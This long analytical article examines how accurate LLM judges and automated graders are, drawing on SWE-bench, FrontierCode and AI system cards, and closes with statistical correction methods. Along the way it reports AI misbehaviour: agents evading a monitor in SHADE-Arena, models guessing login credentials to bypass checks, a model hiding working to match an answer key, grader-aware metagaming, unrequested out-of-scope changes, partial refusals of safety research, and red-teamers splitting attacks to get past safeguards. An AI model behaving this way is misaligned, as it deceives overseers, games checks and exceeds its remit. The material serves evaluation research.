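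Only one of those four had a fault in its main function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or poor documentation. One was a function for cutting a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji. It passed all 26 tests and worked as well as the human version, but it ignored an existing helper function and repeated unnecessary checks. METR estimated that fixing it would take 15 minutes. On average, the four would need 26 minutes of work each, while the original developers had taken 1.3 hours per task across the full set.

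Even if half of all test-passing code had been ready to merge, a sample of only four would contain no such case about 6% of the time. The reviewers were METR staff, not the maintainers who decide what a project accepts, and they knew that a model had written the code. They didn't review any human code for comparison, so the study can't show how much of it they would have rejected.

### Blind review by maintainers

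METR fixed most of these problems in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches, or sets of code changes, that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, which are three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason.

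The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but METR hid who had written each one. METR handed out the patches in waves, with no more than one solution to each problem per wave. Acceptance rates didn't change noticeably between waves, so seeing a problem repeatedly probably didn't make the maintainers stricter or more lenient.

The blinding wasn't perfect, since a maintainer might remember a human patch that the project had already merged, or recognise a model's style. Maintainers would probably be more likely to accept patches they recognised as human, and might be harsher on patches they recognised as a model's. Both effects would make the models look worse by comparison. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

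METR mixed in 47 original human patches, all already merged by the projects, to measure the maintainers' inconsistency. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate became an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because all the human patches had passed the tests.

Before this adjustment, the models' average acceptance rate was 34.9 points below their average test score. Afterwards, it was 24.2 points below.

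| | Passed the tests | Acceptable to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | about 58% | about 23% |
| Adjusted for human patches | about 58% | about 33% |

The adjustment is reasonable, but 47 patches are a small sample. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR's published margin of error leaves out this uncertainty, though even a 15-point gap is large.

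The division also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If *g* is the share of patches that are good enough to merge and *b* is the chance of accepting one that isn't, then

share accepted = 0.68 × *g* + *b* × (1 − *g*).

The maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed the tests. If *b* is zero, as METR assumes, about 58% of the test-passing patches were good enough, but this falls to 51% if *b* is 10%. METR says that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the test-passing patches.

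The gap also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The study had only one maintainer each for Sphinx and pytest, so it can't show whether pytest has higher standards or just had a stricter reviewer.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke something else, so passing them was a clear grading error. Others worked but were too long or didn't follow the project's conventions. Passing these was correct as a test of whether the code worked, but the project couldn't use them as they were. A SWE-bench score therefore overstates the share of working patches and, by a larger margin, the share of mergeable ones.

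The difference between the automated tests' results and the maintainers' decisions is large when METR converts them into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. These are rough estimates, because most SWE-bench tasks fall in a narrow range of lengths. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer's comments.

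METR assumed that the tests reject no good patches, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. OpenAI found faults in more than half of the problems it audited, while METR's maintainers, in a small check of failed patches from 27 problems, found only one problem where the tests had rejected a good patch. But OpenAI was looking for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR would find an error only if a model had written a good patch that the tests rejected. OpenAI also chose problems on which o3 often failed, and METR's 27 weren't a random sample. METR's main result doesn't depend much on this assumption, because correcting for the one error in 27 barely changed the scores.

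### FrontierCode and changes nobody requested

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, tries to grade whether code is mergeable, which METR's maintainers had judged. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and defined what "mergeable" means for their project. Software tests, rubrics, and other checks cover correctness, the quality of the model's own tests, style, and whether the model kept to the task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the current version as pairing hidden tests with a rubric written by maintainers.

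Cognition reports that FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. For example, if SWE-Bench Pro accepted half of all bad patches, FrontierCode would accept about 10%. A grader can lower its false positive rate just by rejecting more patches of every kind, so the figure is informative only alongside the share of good patches that FrontierCode rejects.

Anthropic reports that FrontierCode's grader penalised Claude Opus 5 for making changes beyond the task, and that a short instruction recovered most of the lost score. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays Anthropic's view that the model also judges the scope of a task poorly and over-engineers its work in biology.

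Penalising unrequested changes is correct by FrontierCode's stated standard, which includes scope discipline. The people who wrote the tasks would have to review the extra code. Each additional change takes time to check and could introduce a bug, even if it works today. A grader that ignored unrequested changes would give the model too much credit.

A model can't be expected to guess an arbitrary detail that the task doesn't state, such as that a function must be called `get_annotation`. OpenAI called SWE-Bench Pro tasks broken when their tests enforced details that a model couldn't reasonably infer. But an experienced programmer would know without being told that a bug fix shouldn't include unrelated changes, so it is more reasonable to test for that.

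The short instruction raised the score, but this doesn't show whether the penalties were fair. Opus 5 may have been making unnecessary changes and stopped when told to. The score could also have risen if the grader had wrongly counted necessary changes as excessive and Opus 5 then made fewer of them. For example, renaming a function means updating every file that uses it. A model-graded check might count those updates as outside the task, although the code would break without them.

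To tell these explanations apart, Cognition could ask the maintainers to review a sample of the penalised patches without seeing the grader's verdicts. If the maintainers would have refused the extra changes, the grader applied its standard correctly; otherwise, it under-credited Opus 5. Cognition should also include some human-written patches, as METR did, to see how consistent the maintainers are.

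If the penalties turn out to be fair, the scores with and without the instruction are both valid. The lower score measures what a maintainer gets from Opus 5 by default, and the higher one measures what the model can do when told to keep its changes small. A comparison with another developer's model is fair only if both models receive the same instruction.

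## What developers report about checking their graders

Anyone who wants to know how much a grader affected a model's score usually has to start with the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and results. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 covers dozens of tests. LLM judges graded many of them, and most of the judges were other Claude models.

### The graders behind Claude Opus 5's scores

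The table collects what Anthropic states about each grader where it reports the result.

| Test | Grader | Prompt or rubric | Human check of the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not given | None reported |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | Claude Opus 4.7 | Not given | None reported |
| DRACO (research reports) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Public prompt, expert rubrics | None reported |
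| Legal Agent Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Open-source rubrics | None reported |
| HealthBench and HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 4.8 | Physicians' rubrics | None reported |
| IMO 2026 | Panel of three models | Model-written rubric, not printed | "Human experts" marked 6 of 24 solutions |
| Political even-handedness | "A Claude grader" | Open-source test | None reported |
| Harmful and benign requests | Not named | Rubric for each risk area, not printed | Internal policy experts read transcripts, no agreement figure |
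| Automated behavioural audit | Claude Mythos 5 | Short definition of each trait | Experts read hundreds of transcripts, no agreement figure |

None of these descriptions includes an error rate, and the olympiad is the only test where Anthropic published human marks for answers that the judges had also marked. Other comparisons may exist, since a developer may validate a grader once and then use it for several models without mentioning the check again. Anthropic says its harmlessness tests largely follow the method in the card it published for Claude Sonnet 5 in June.

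For Humanity's Last Exam, the missing comparison probably matters little, because the grader matches short answers to an answer key, which is one of the easier tasks for a model. At the error rates Luong and colleagues measured for their answer matcher, a model that answered 57% of the questions correctly would score 56.3%, Opus 5's score without tools. The errors Zhai and colleagues found in the exam's answer key are a bigger problem.

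When Opus 5 could search the web, Anthropic added a second grading step. Claude Opus 4.8 read every transcript for signs that Opus 5 had found the exam's answers online, and Anthropic regraded confirmed cases as incorrect. This step can also miss a copied answer or wrongly mark an honest one as incorrect. Anthropic doesn't state how many answers it regraded.

### Two graders in one row

The choice of judge matters much more for longer answers. DRACO's developers found that switching judges could change absolute scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the tested systems. Anthropic replaced the original judge, Gemini 3 Pro, because it was no longer available, and warns that its DRACO scores are not directly comparable with the published ones.

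The same caution applies to HealthBench Professional, where Anthropic's summary table lists Opus 5 at 59.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5. Claude Opus 4.8 graded Opus 5, but the competitors' figures come from their developers' own cards or from leaderboards, and OpenAI's grader for this benchmark is GPT-5.4. The 0.7-point difference could easily come from the graders. The length adjustment adds uncertainty, because it took 13.6 points off Opus 5's raw score of 73.4. DRACO's stable ordering is a reason to trust comparisons only when the same judge grades every model.

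### Fifty-six verdicts on one piece of work

Small grading errors can have large effects when a task has many criteria and the model must meet all of them. The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal software company Harvey, gives a model a lawyer's assignment with a file of documents. The assignments Anthropic ran have between 23 and 194 criteria each, with a median of 56. Opus 5 met 93.74% of the criteria but passed 23.58% of the assignments.

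Suppose a piece of work meets all 56 criteria, and the judge wrongly rejects each one with a probability of just 1%. If these errors are independent, the work passes with probability

0.99⁵⁶ = 57%.

If a judge wrongly fails each criterion 1% of the time, and its errors are independent, perfect work has a 14% chance of passing all 194 criteria. That error rate would barely change the criterion score, but it would fail nearly half of the perfect work on a typical assignment. A judge can also pass work that should fail. If it overlooks one kind of fault 20% of the time, it will pass 20% of the work whose only flaw is a single fault of that kind.

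The real effect is probably smaller than the independent case suggests, because errors tend to cluster. If Opus 5's failures had been independent, it would have passed only about 3% of assignments with 56 criteria. The judge's mistakes may cluster too, on long documents or unclear rubrics. Still, the pass rate is clearly fragile. On Harvey's private set of assignments, Opus 5 met slightly more of the criteria (94.1%) but passed only half as many assignments (11.7%). A human check of this benchmark would have to report both the judge's accuracy on single criteria and how often it got a whole assignment right.

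### Faults that Anthropic did look for

Anthropic reports more checks on software tests, answer keys and the handling of files than on LLM judges. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy, and hidden tests compare the rebuilt program's behaviour with the original's. Anthropic first ran the original programs through these tests. It dropped the 34 of 200 tasks in which the original scored below 90%, and in the rest it counted only the tests that the original passed.

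Anthropic found a different fault in DRACO. Earlier Claude models had to put their final report between two tags, and when they left out the tags, a complete report was scored as empty. Opus 5 instead wrote its report to a file. In control runs, this recovered the lost marks without otherwise changing the scores. For the legal benchmark, Anthropic fixed how its software displayed tracked changes and recovered answers that had been cut off. It estimates that these changes raise any model's pass rate by 0.5 to 1 point.

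Each of these repairs fixes cases where a grader gave too little credit. To look for cases where a grader gives too much, an evaluator could give the DRACO judge some good reports along with copies that contain altered facts, much as Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in olympiad proofs.

### Which errors are dangerous

In most benchmarks, over-credit makes a model look better than it is, and under-credit makes it look worse. In safety tests, the more dangerous error depends on what the test measures. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help with something harmful, such as making a biological weapon. Under-credit there hides an ability that the developer needs to know about, so a lenient judge errs on the side of caution. A harmlessness test measures whether the model avoids giving harmful help, so a lenient judge is dangerous because over-credit hides harmful answers.

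Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable on two long virology tasks, and Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one and 0.872 on the other. Stricter grading that lowered the first score by a quarter of one percent would have brought it down to the threshold. That would have made little difference, because Anthropic already treats models of this class as able to give significant help with known weapons and applies matching protections. Giving a model too little credit is most dangerous when a low score would lead a developer to leave a safeguard off.

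Anthropic tries to avoid under-crediting the model in these tests by running them on several versions of it, including one without harmlessness training, and reporting the highest score. This helps when a version refuses to answer or has an unlucky run, but not when the grader fails to recognise a valid approach, since every version that uses the approach loses the same points.

Some tests avoid the problem because they don't need a judge's opinion. In one, models predict how well RNA sequences perform, and the partner company Dyno Therapeutics compares the predictions with unpublished measurements. But for a test about the screening that DNA suppliers use, Anthropic reports that results on some criteria vary between models because of how it is graded, and it is not confident that differences in scores reflect differences in ability.

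A high score can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a simulated social media influence campaign. The version without harmlessness training scored in the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models were near the top of the scale and the campaign's targets were simulated. Checking the grader against experts wouldn't remove either objection. It could show whether experts would also have called the campaign competent, but not whether real people would have believed it.

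### Harmless answers and needless refusals

Harmful answers are now so rare that a small rate of grading errors can substantially change how many are reported. Anthropic tests single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It reports that 96.34% of Opus 5's answers were harmless when the model ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives a model), which leaves 3.66% marked as harmful. The table shows what the true share of harmful answers would be under different assumptions about the grader.

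| Harmful answers the grader passes | Harmless answers it flags | True share of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.7% |
| 30% | 0% | 5.2% |
| 0% | 2% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 2% | 2.4% |

In the third row, more than half of the answers marked as harmful are harmless. The printed margin of error, 0.16 points, reflects only how much the result would vary with a different sample of answers and doesn't account for these marking errors.

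Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, lower than Opus 5, but Anthropic gives a reason to think that strict grading explains some of the difference. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give practical advice on reducing harm. Anthropic says it deliberately grades conservatively so that it can see more kinds of failure, and that the grader flagged many answers that actively discouraged drug use. The grader may therefore have scored Fable 5.1 too low, although some of the advice may have been too detailed. Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations by publishing the share of flagged answers that its policy experts also consider harmful. The experts would also need to read some unflagged answers, since a grader instructed to be strict can still miss harmful answers.

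Developers usually report needless refusals alongside harmful answers. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol on both, and Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign requests when run without a system prompt. Reporting both figures exposes a model that gets a good harmlessness score by refusing everything. It offers less protection against a lenient grader, which could count the partial help of a model that always hedges as harmless in one test and as a proper answer in the other.

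Scores can also change after publication. The following are harmless response rates in the Claude.ai app, which adds safety instructions to the system prompt.

| Model | July card | September card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.51% | 99.54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.54% | 98.54% |

In July, Fable 5 and Opus 5 were practically tied. By September, Fable 5 led by a full percentage point because its share of harmful answers had fallen from 1.49% to 0.46%. That drop is several times larger than the printed margins of error. Anthropic attributes differences from earlier system cards to routine evaluation updates. A new grader for every model probably doesn't explain the drop, because Opus 5's figure didn't change, but the published figures don't show whether the prompts, the system prompt or the grading changed for Fable 5.

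Checking the grader against people would be easy for some of these tests. The suite of longer conversations about elections has only 120, and Opus 5 handled 91% of them appropriately. At ten minutes each, one person could mark them all in 20 hours. Anthropic's policy experts already read transcripts in each area and describe patterns, such as weaker responses to requests framed as fiction. If they also recorded a verdict on each conversation before seeing the grader's, Anthropic could calculate the grader's error rate with little extra work.

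### The behavioural audit

Anthropic's automated behavioural audit relies even more heavily on LLM judges. An investigator model puts the tested model in simulated situations, such as a user asking for help with fraud or a coding job where it could ignore an instruction. The investigator can invent users, supply tools and restart a conversation to try a different approach. Anthropic ran about 3,200 of these investigations on Opus 5, and Mythos 5 then scored each one on several dozen traits, including deception, reckless tool use and cooperation with misuse.

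Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on which situations it chose. Using them this way is sensible, and it also removes the effect of some judge errors. If Mythos 5 overlooked 30% of bad behaviour by every model, the models would still be in the right order.

The comparison becomes unreliable if some models' bad behaviour is easier to notice. Suppose two models each misbehave in 4% of investigations, and the judge catches 90% of cases from the model that admits them afterwards but 60% from the one that doesn't. The reported rates would be 3.6% and 2.4%, so the more honest model would look 50% worse. This concern is realistic because Anthropic found that Opus 5 had become much better at disclosing bad or lazy behaviour. The judge also reads the model's actions and reasoning, which should reduce the difference in detection, but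 only a comparison with human readers could show by how much.

Self-preference is less of a worry here than in most comparisons. Mythos 5 gave Opus 5 better overall alignment scores than it gave itself. In September, Anthropic published a direct test in which a judge scored the same transcripts of unacceptable behaviour twice, once when told that Claude had produced them and once when told that another company's model had. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards Claude by 0.1 points out of 10, and was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind.

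A bias of 0.1 points would largely cancel out when every tested model is a Claude model, as in Anthropic's published audit results. It would matter more in a close comparison with a competitor's model. The test also can't detect favouritism that doesn't depend on a label.

Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots of the audit:

- unrealistic situations
- flaws in the simulated computers
- very long tasks
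- several models working together
- languages other than English
- the later effects of a successful jailbreak
- impossible tasks

All seven concern the situations in which the audit observes a model. None concerns how often the judge misreads what happened.

For both cards, Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment chapter and access to internal discussions, and asked it to look for misrepresentations. In July, for example, Mythos 5 reported that the draft understated internal measurements of Opus 5 making confident claims and later retracting them, and Anthropic revised the text. The review is a good check on whether the chapter matches the records, but a weak check on the audit's scoring, because Mythos 5 was also the judge and could repeat its own mistakes.

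### Testing a monitor with planted misbehaviour

Anthropic comes closest to publishing an error rate for a safety grader with SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent receives an ordinary task and a harmful side task and is told to complete both without arousing suspicion. A second model, the monitor, reads the record and scores how suspicious it looks. For Mythos 5.1, the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8 with the prompt Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents at work. Because the evaluators planted the side task, they know the agent was trying to misbehave.

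Mythos 5.1 completed the side task without being caught in 16% to 17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in about 25% when it couldn't. These percentages include attempts in which the agent failed at the side task, so they are lower than the monitor's false acceptance rates. If the agent had succeeded in half of its attempts, a monitor that could read its reasoning would have missed about a third of the successes. But Anthropic searched for the instructions that made each agent hardest to catch and reported the agent's best result, so a typical attempt should be easier to spot.

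The figures also depend on how suspicious a record must look before it counts as caught, so judging the monitor properly requires knowing what share of innocent records it flags at the same threshold.

Tests with planted cases are valuable because checking real traffic by hand takes a very large sample. Anthropic's monitoring found Fable 5.1 circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual outputs), but that counts only the cases the monitor caught. To say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 of the completions it passed contain a violation, people would need to read about 30,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no violations. Planted cases give a useful answer with far fewer records, as long as they resemble what a model would really do.

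Other automated classifiers in the same card tend to undercount, whereas the harmlessness grader is deliberately conservative and probably overcounts harmful answers. One of these classifiers searches training records for cases in which a model's final report contradicts what it did. It flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's records in a set of environments that earlier models had also used, but that figure is probably too low because Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear cases. Comparing the two percentages directly would suggest, without good reason, that lying about work is far rarer than harmful advice.

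Early in training, Anthropic found a problem through manual review that its automatic monitoring had trouble catching. Some training tasks showed the model a login screen but gave it no password, and the software that checked whether the task was complete rewarded the model for getting past the screen anyway. In a follow-up test, every Claude model Anthropic tested tried to guess the login details in every run. Anthropic explains that its classifiers often couldn't identify what counted as cheating in such complicated tasks.

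### When the model thinks about its grader

A grader's error rate can also change because the tested model has learned to anticipate the grader. Anthropic describes a multiple-choice accounting question on which Opus 5 calculated an answer of $3,300, which was not among the options. The model chose $3,600 as its guess at the answer key and left out the line of working that would have shown the mismatch. A grader that only compares the chosen letter with the key would accept the guess if it matched. An LLM judge reading the explanation would see a calculation that looks tidy but omits one figure.

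Models can produce wrong answers that are harder to catch than those in an older validation sample. Anthropic had Opus 4.8 count how often Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader during training on tasks whose instructions didn't mention one. Mythos 5.1 did this in most of the long coding tasks at the start of that training, and in about 5% of the tasks about alignment by the end. A model can think about a grader without deceiving it, and Anthropic doesn't believe that most of these cases led to cheating.

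OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on the same behaviour, which it calls verbalized metagaming. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests. It now warns that seeing no failures in the tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should take into account the model's awareness of being tested and the limits of monitoring. This is a good reason to validate a grader again with answers from each new model, since a judge that caught every bluff by last year's models may still miss the omitted line in the accounting answer.

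### Outside testers

Someone still has to decide whether the problems that outside testers report count as failures. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, reported 11 possible breaks after about 74 hours of work. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts. In one case, the model had found and repaired a weakness, which its rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had divided an attack into requests that each looked harmless. Four of those ten sessions produced a working attack, each with help from a less capable second model.

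The number of failures is therefore 11, four or zero, depending on whether the evaluator counts every suspected break, every session that ended in a working attack, or only attacks that Fable 5.1 produced alone. Anthropic describes the cases in enough detail for readers to work out each count. Someone worried about what an attacker could do with several models might reasonably prefer four, though Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. More accurate grading wouldn't settle which number to use, because that depends on what counts as a failure.

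The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 5 for behaviour that could undermine safety research. Anthropic reprints the institute's findings word for word, which prevents the developer from softening them. Some results could be scored against a known answer. For example, Opus 5 could tell real records of its use from artificial copies 95% of the time, and the testers knew which were real. The institute also found that Opus 5 partly refused to help with safety research in 11.1% of cases, compared with 7.2% for Mythos 5. Scoring these cases takes judgement, because a reply that does most of a task and questions the rest might or might not be counted as a partial refusal. The 3.9-point gap therefore depends on consistent labelling.

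Automatic checks can replace judgement when an attack has a concrete goal. In Anthropic's tests of its cybersecurity safeguards, an attacking model tries to get the tested model's help with tasks such as encrypting files on an isolated computer, and software checks whether the attack succeeded. A model separately checks for cheating. Anthropic switched to a newer model for this before the September results, then reran the whole test for the four models it compared. This avoids the problem in the HealthBench Professional comparison, where the models had different graders.

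### Cost, speed and confidentiality

Anthropic's several reasons for limiting other kinds of human testing could also explain why it publishes so few human checks of its graders. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran only automated biology tests, because it judged the model no more dangerous than Mythos 5 and saved the expensive studies with human participants for models that advance the frontier. This is reasonable for a study that may take weeks, but checking a grader takes much less work because experts only have to mark existing answers.

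If a grader scores a new model too low, the developer may use that score to justify skipping the human tests that would have revealed the mistake. That doesn't seem to have happened with Opus 5, whose automated scores were about as good as Mythos 5's. Anthropic ranked Opus 5 lower because of other evidence, including a trial in which each model had 24 hours to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in the other.

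Developers also have little time between finishing a model and releasing it. The 2026 olympiad ended eight days before Anthropic published its results. But most of the graders in the Opus 5 card were models that Anthropic had already released, so its staff could have compared the graders' scores with experts' scores on earlier models' answers well in advance. They would then have needed only a smaller sample of the new model's answers to check whether the error rates had changed.

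Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold biology questions, dangerous answers and the exact instructions given to a monitor, but not the grader's error rates. A developer could state that two virologists marked 200 answers, and report how many only the virologists accepted and how many only the judge accepted, without revealing anything about how to make a weapon.

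## Correcting a model grader with a sample of human grades

If a developer published such counts, readers could use them to correct the reported score. As with the fire-safety judge, the apparent pass rate is *p* × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − *p*) × false acceptance rate, where *p* is the share of answers that are correct. Solving this for *p* gives

*p* = (apparent pass rate − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate).

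In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the grader's acceptance rate for correct answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. When J is zero, the grader accepts both equally often, and no formula can recover the true score from its verdicts. When J is small but positive, the correction magnifies errors in the numerator. The formula also gives an impossible negative score whenever the apparent pass rate is below the estimated false acceptance rate.

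GPT-5's false acceptance rate of 7 in 48 (14.6%), from the proofs that Mahdavi and colleagues had it grade, shows how much the correction can matter. Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of problems, and the grader also rejects 5% of correct proofs. Out of 1,000 proofs, the grader accepts 47.5 of the 50 correct ones and about 138.5 of the 950 wrong ones. It reports 18.6%, nearly four times the true rate. The correction recovers the right figure:

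(0.186 − 0.146) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.146) = 0.05.

### Why more model grading doesn't help

This calculation treats the false acceptance rate of 14.6% as exact, but 7 in 48 is compatible with a rate from about 7% to 27%. At 7%, the corrected pass rate would be 13%. At 18.6%, it would be zero, because the wrong proofs alone would explain every acceptance. The data therefore fit any true pass rate from 0% to about 13%. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval formula, which adjusts for small samples, gives nearly the same range, 0% to 14%, if the false rejection rate is exactly 5%.

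Grading more proofs with GPT-5 would barely narrow this range. If *a* is the apparent pass rate, *f* the false acceptance rate and J the denominator above, the squared standard error of the corrected score is about

[*a*(1 − *a*) / *n* + (1 − *p*)² × *f*(1 − *f*) / *m*] / J²,

where *n* is the number of answers the model grades and *m* is the number of wrong answers people used to measure *f*. (A third term covers uncertainty in the false rejection rate, which this example ignores.) Increasing *n* shrinks only the first term. With *m* at 48, the standard error is 7.7 percentage points for 100 model-graded proofs, 6.2 for 1,000 and 6.0 for 10,000, and it never falls below 6.0. Getting it down to 2 points would take about 430 wrong proofs that people had checked.

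For comparison, experts who graded 48 randomly chosen proofs and ignored GPT-5 would get a standard error of 3.1 points. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method beats human grading alone only for some combinations of error rates and true score.

They also show how to get a narrower interval from a fixed number of human grades. An evaluator starts with a pilot of about ten correct and ten wrong answers, then chooses the mix of further answers that narrows the interval most. In the example, the best mix is about 31 wrong proofs for every correct one, because nearly all the proofs are wrong and false acceptances cause nearly all the uncertainty. The method requires answers that people have already sorted into correct and wrong, usually from older models.

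### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that corrects an average directly, without estimating the two error rates. With 10,000 answers from the model in the example, it could go as follows:

1. The judge grades all 10,000 answers and accepts 18.6%.
2. The evaluator draws 200 of them at random, and experts grade these without seeing the judge's verdicts. They accept 10.
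3. The judge had accepted 37 of the same 200, so the average human-minus-model difference is (10 − 37) / 200, or −13.5 points.
4. Adding this to the judge's average gives 18.6 − 13.5 = 5.1%.

The result is unbiased: over many random samples, it would be right on average, however bad the judge is. The correction removes only the judge's differences from the experts, so the experts' own mistakes remain. The method also works for marks out of 7 or 100, since it uses only the difference between the judge's mark and the expert's.

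The correction is more complicated when people grade individual parts but the score applies to the whole. In web search, for example, people rate single documents, but a common measure scores the whole list of results for a query. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the correction to this case and tests it on a public benchmark and a live product. Rubric benchmarks have a similar mismatch when an answer must meet every criterion to pass.

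Unbiased doesn't mean precise. *PPI++* (2023) points out that with a poor judge, the original method can give a wider interval than the human grades alone. It adds a weight, which the data determine:

estimate = human average + weight × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample).

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. This form of the formula shows that the judge contributes a hint about whether the human-graded sample was typical. In the example, the best weight is about 0.25. If the judge had accepted 25% of the sample instead of 18.5%, that would mean the sample probably contained too many good answers, and the estimate would drop from 5.0% to 3.4%.

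The table compares the expected precision of four methods when people grade 200 random answers and the judge grades 10,000.

| Method | Standard error in points |
|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 1.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 3.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, original | 2.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 1.4 |

Two of the three corrections are worse than discarding the judge's verdicts, and the third is only slightly better, because so few of the proofs the judge accepts are correct.

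### How much human grading a judge can save

The possible saving depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge can multiply the value of each human grade by at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²),

however many answers it grades. In the proof example *ρ*² is 0.20, so 200 human grades are worth about 250. For the fire-safety judge, it is 0.57, so 100 human grades would be worth about 230.

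Their main result is that *ρ*² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge is no better than the model it judges. At best, then, the judge doubles the value of the human grades. The result assumes that

- every answer gets a pass or a fail from both the judge and the people,
- people grade a uniformly random sample,
- the estimate must be unbiased, and
- the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model succeeds.

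The last assumption is how Dorner and colleagues express "no better". It makes most sense when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right. A judge catches every wrong answer but also rejects one in nine of the right ones, so it is also right 90% of the time. Half of the answers it rejects are correct. *ρ*² is then 0.44, and 100 human grades combined with the judge's grades give about as precise an estimate as 180 human grades alone.

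The limit can apply even to a model that solves only 5% of problems, although almost any judge agrees with people more often than that, because swapping "pass" and "fail" leaves the correlation unchanged. It holds whenever a judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than a rule that gives every answer the more common verdict. In the proof example, the judge is right 86% of the time, while rejecting everything would be right 95% of the time. The limit doesn't apply to the fire-safety judge, which agreed with people on 88% of answers, because accepting everything would have agreed on only 72%.

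High agreement between a judge and human graders doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human grades needed. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its answers at random, the judge's verdicts match the correct grades 82% of the time and have no bias on average, but they give no information about which answers are right.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the factor by which a judge could reduce the number of human grades needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench. The factor was often well below two. With pass-or-fail verdicts, it exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict raised the factor slightly, but it stayed below two for models about as good as the judge or better.

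A judge that is more accurate than the tested model can save more human grading. If it makes half as many mistakes, the limit on the saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. This could happen where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where developers have enough data to train a specialised grader. It is least likely for a new frontier model on tasks that are hard to check, where expert grading also costs the most.

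### Separate error rates for each model

Lee and colleagues show that, with the Rogan–Gladen correction, an evaluator can measure a judge's error rates once and use them for every model tested, if the judge's verdicts depend only on whether an answer is correct. The correction then remains valid even when the share of correct answers differs between models, whereas prediction-powered inference needs human grades of each model's own answers.

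But a judge's error rates often depend on which model wrote the answer. o3, for example, was less accurate when grading its own proofs than when grading other models'. Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and its own answers are right 80% of the time. Model A correctly answers every question the judge gets right and half of those the judge gets wrong, for a true score of 90%. Model B answers every question correctly. The judge gives A 90%, because it accepts the wrong answers that match its own, but gives B only 80%. It rejects 11% of A's correct answers and 20% of B's.

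Using one set of error rates for both models can't fix such a ranking. The correction subtracts the same false acceptance rate from both scores and divides both by the same J, so the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. If the raw difference has the wrong sign, the corrected one does too, and it is larger.

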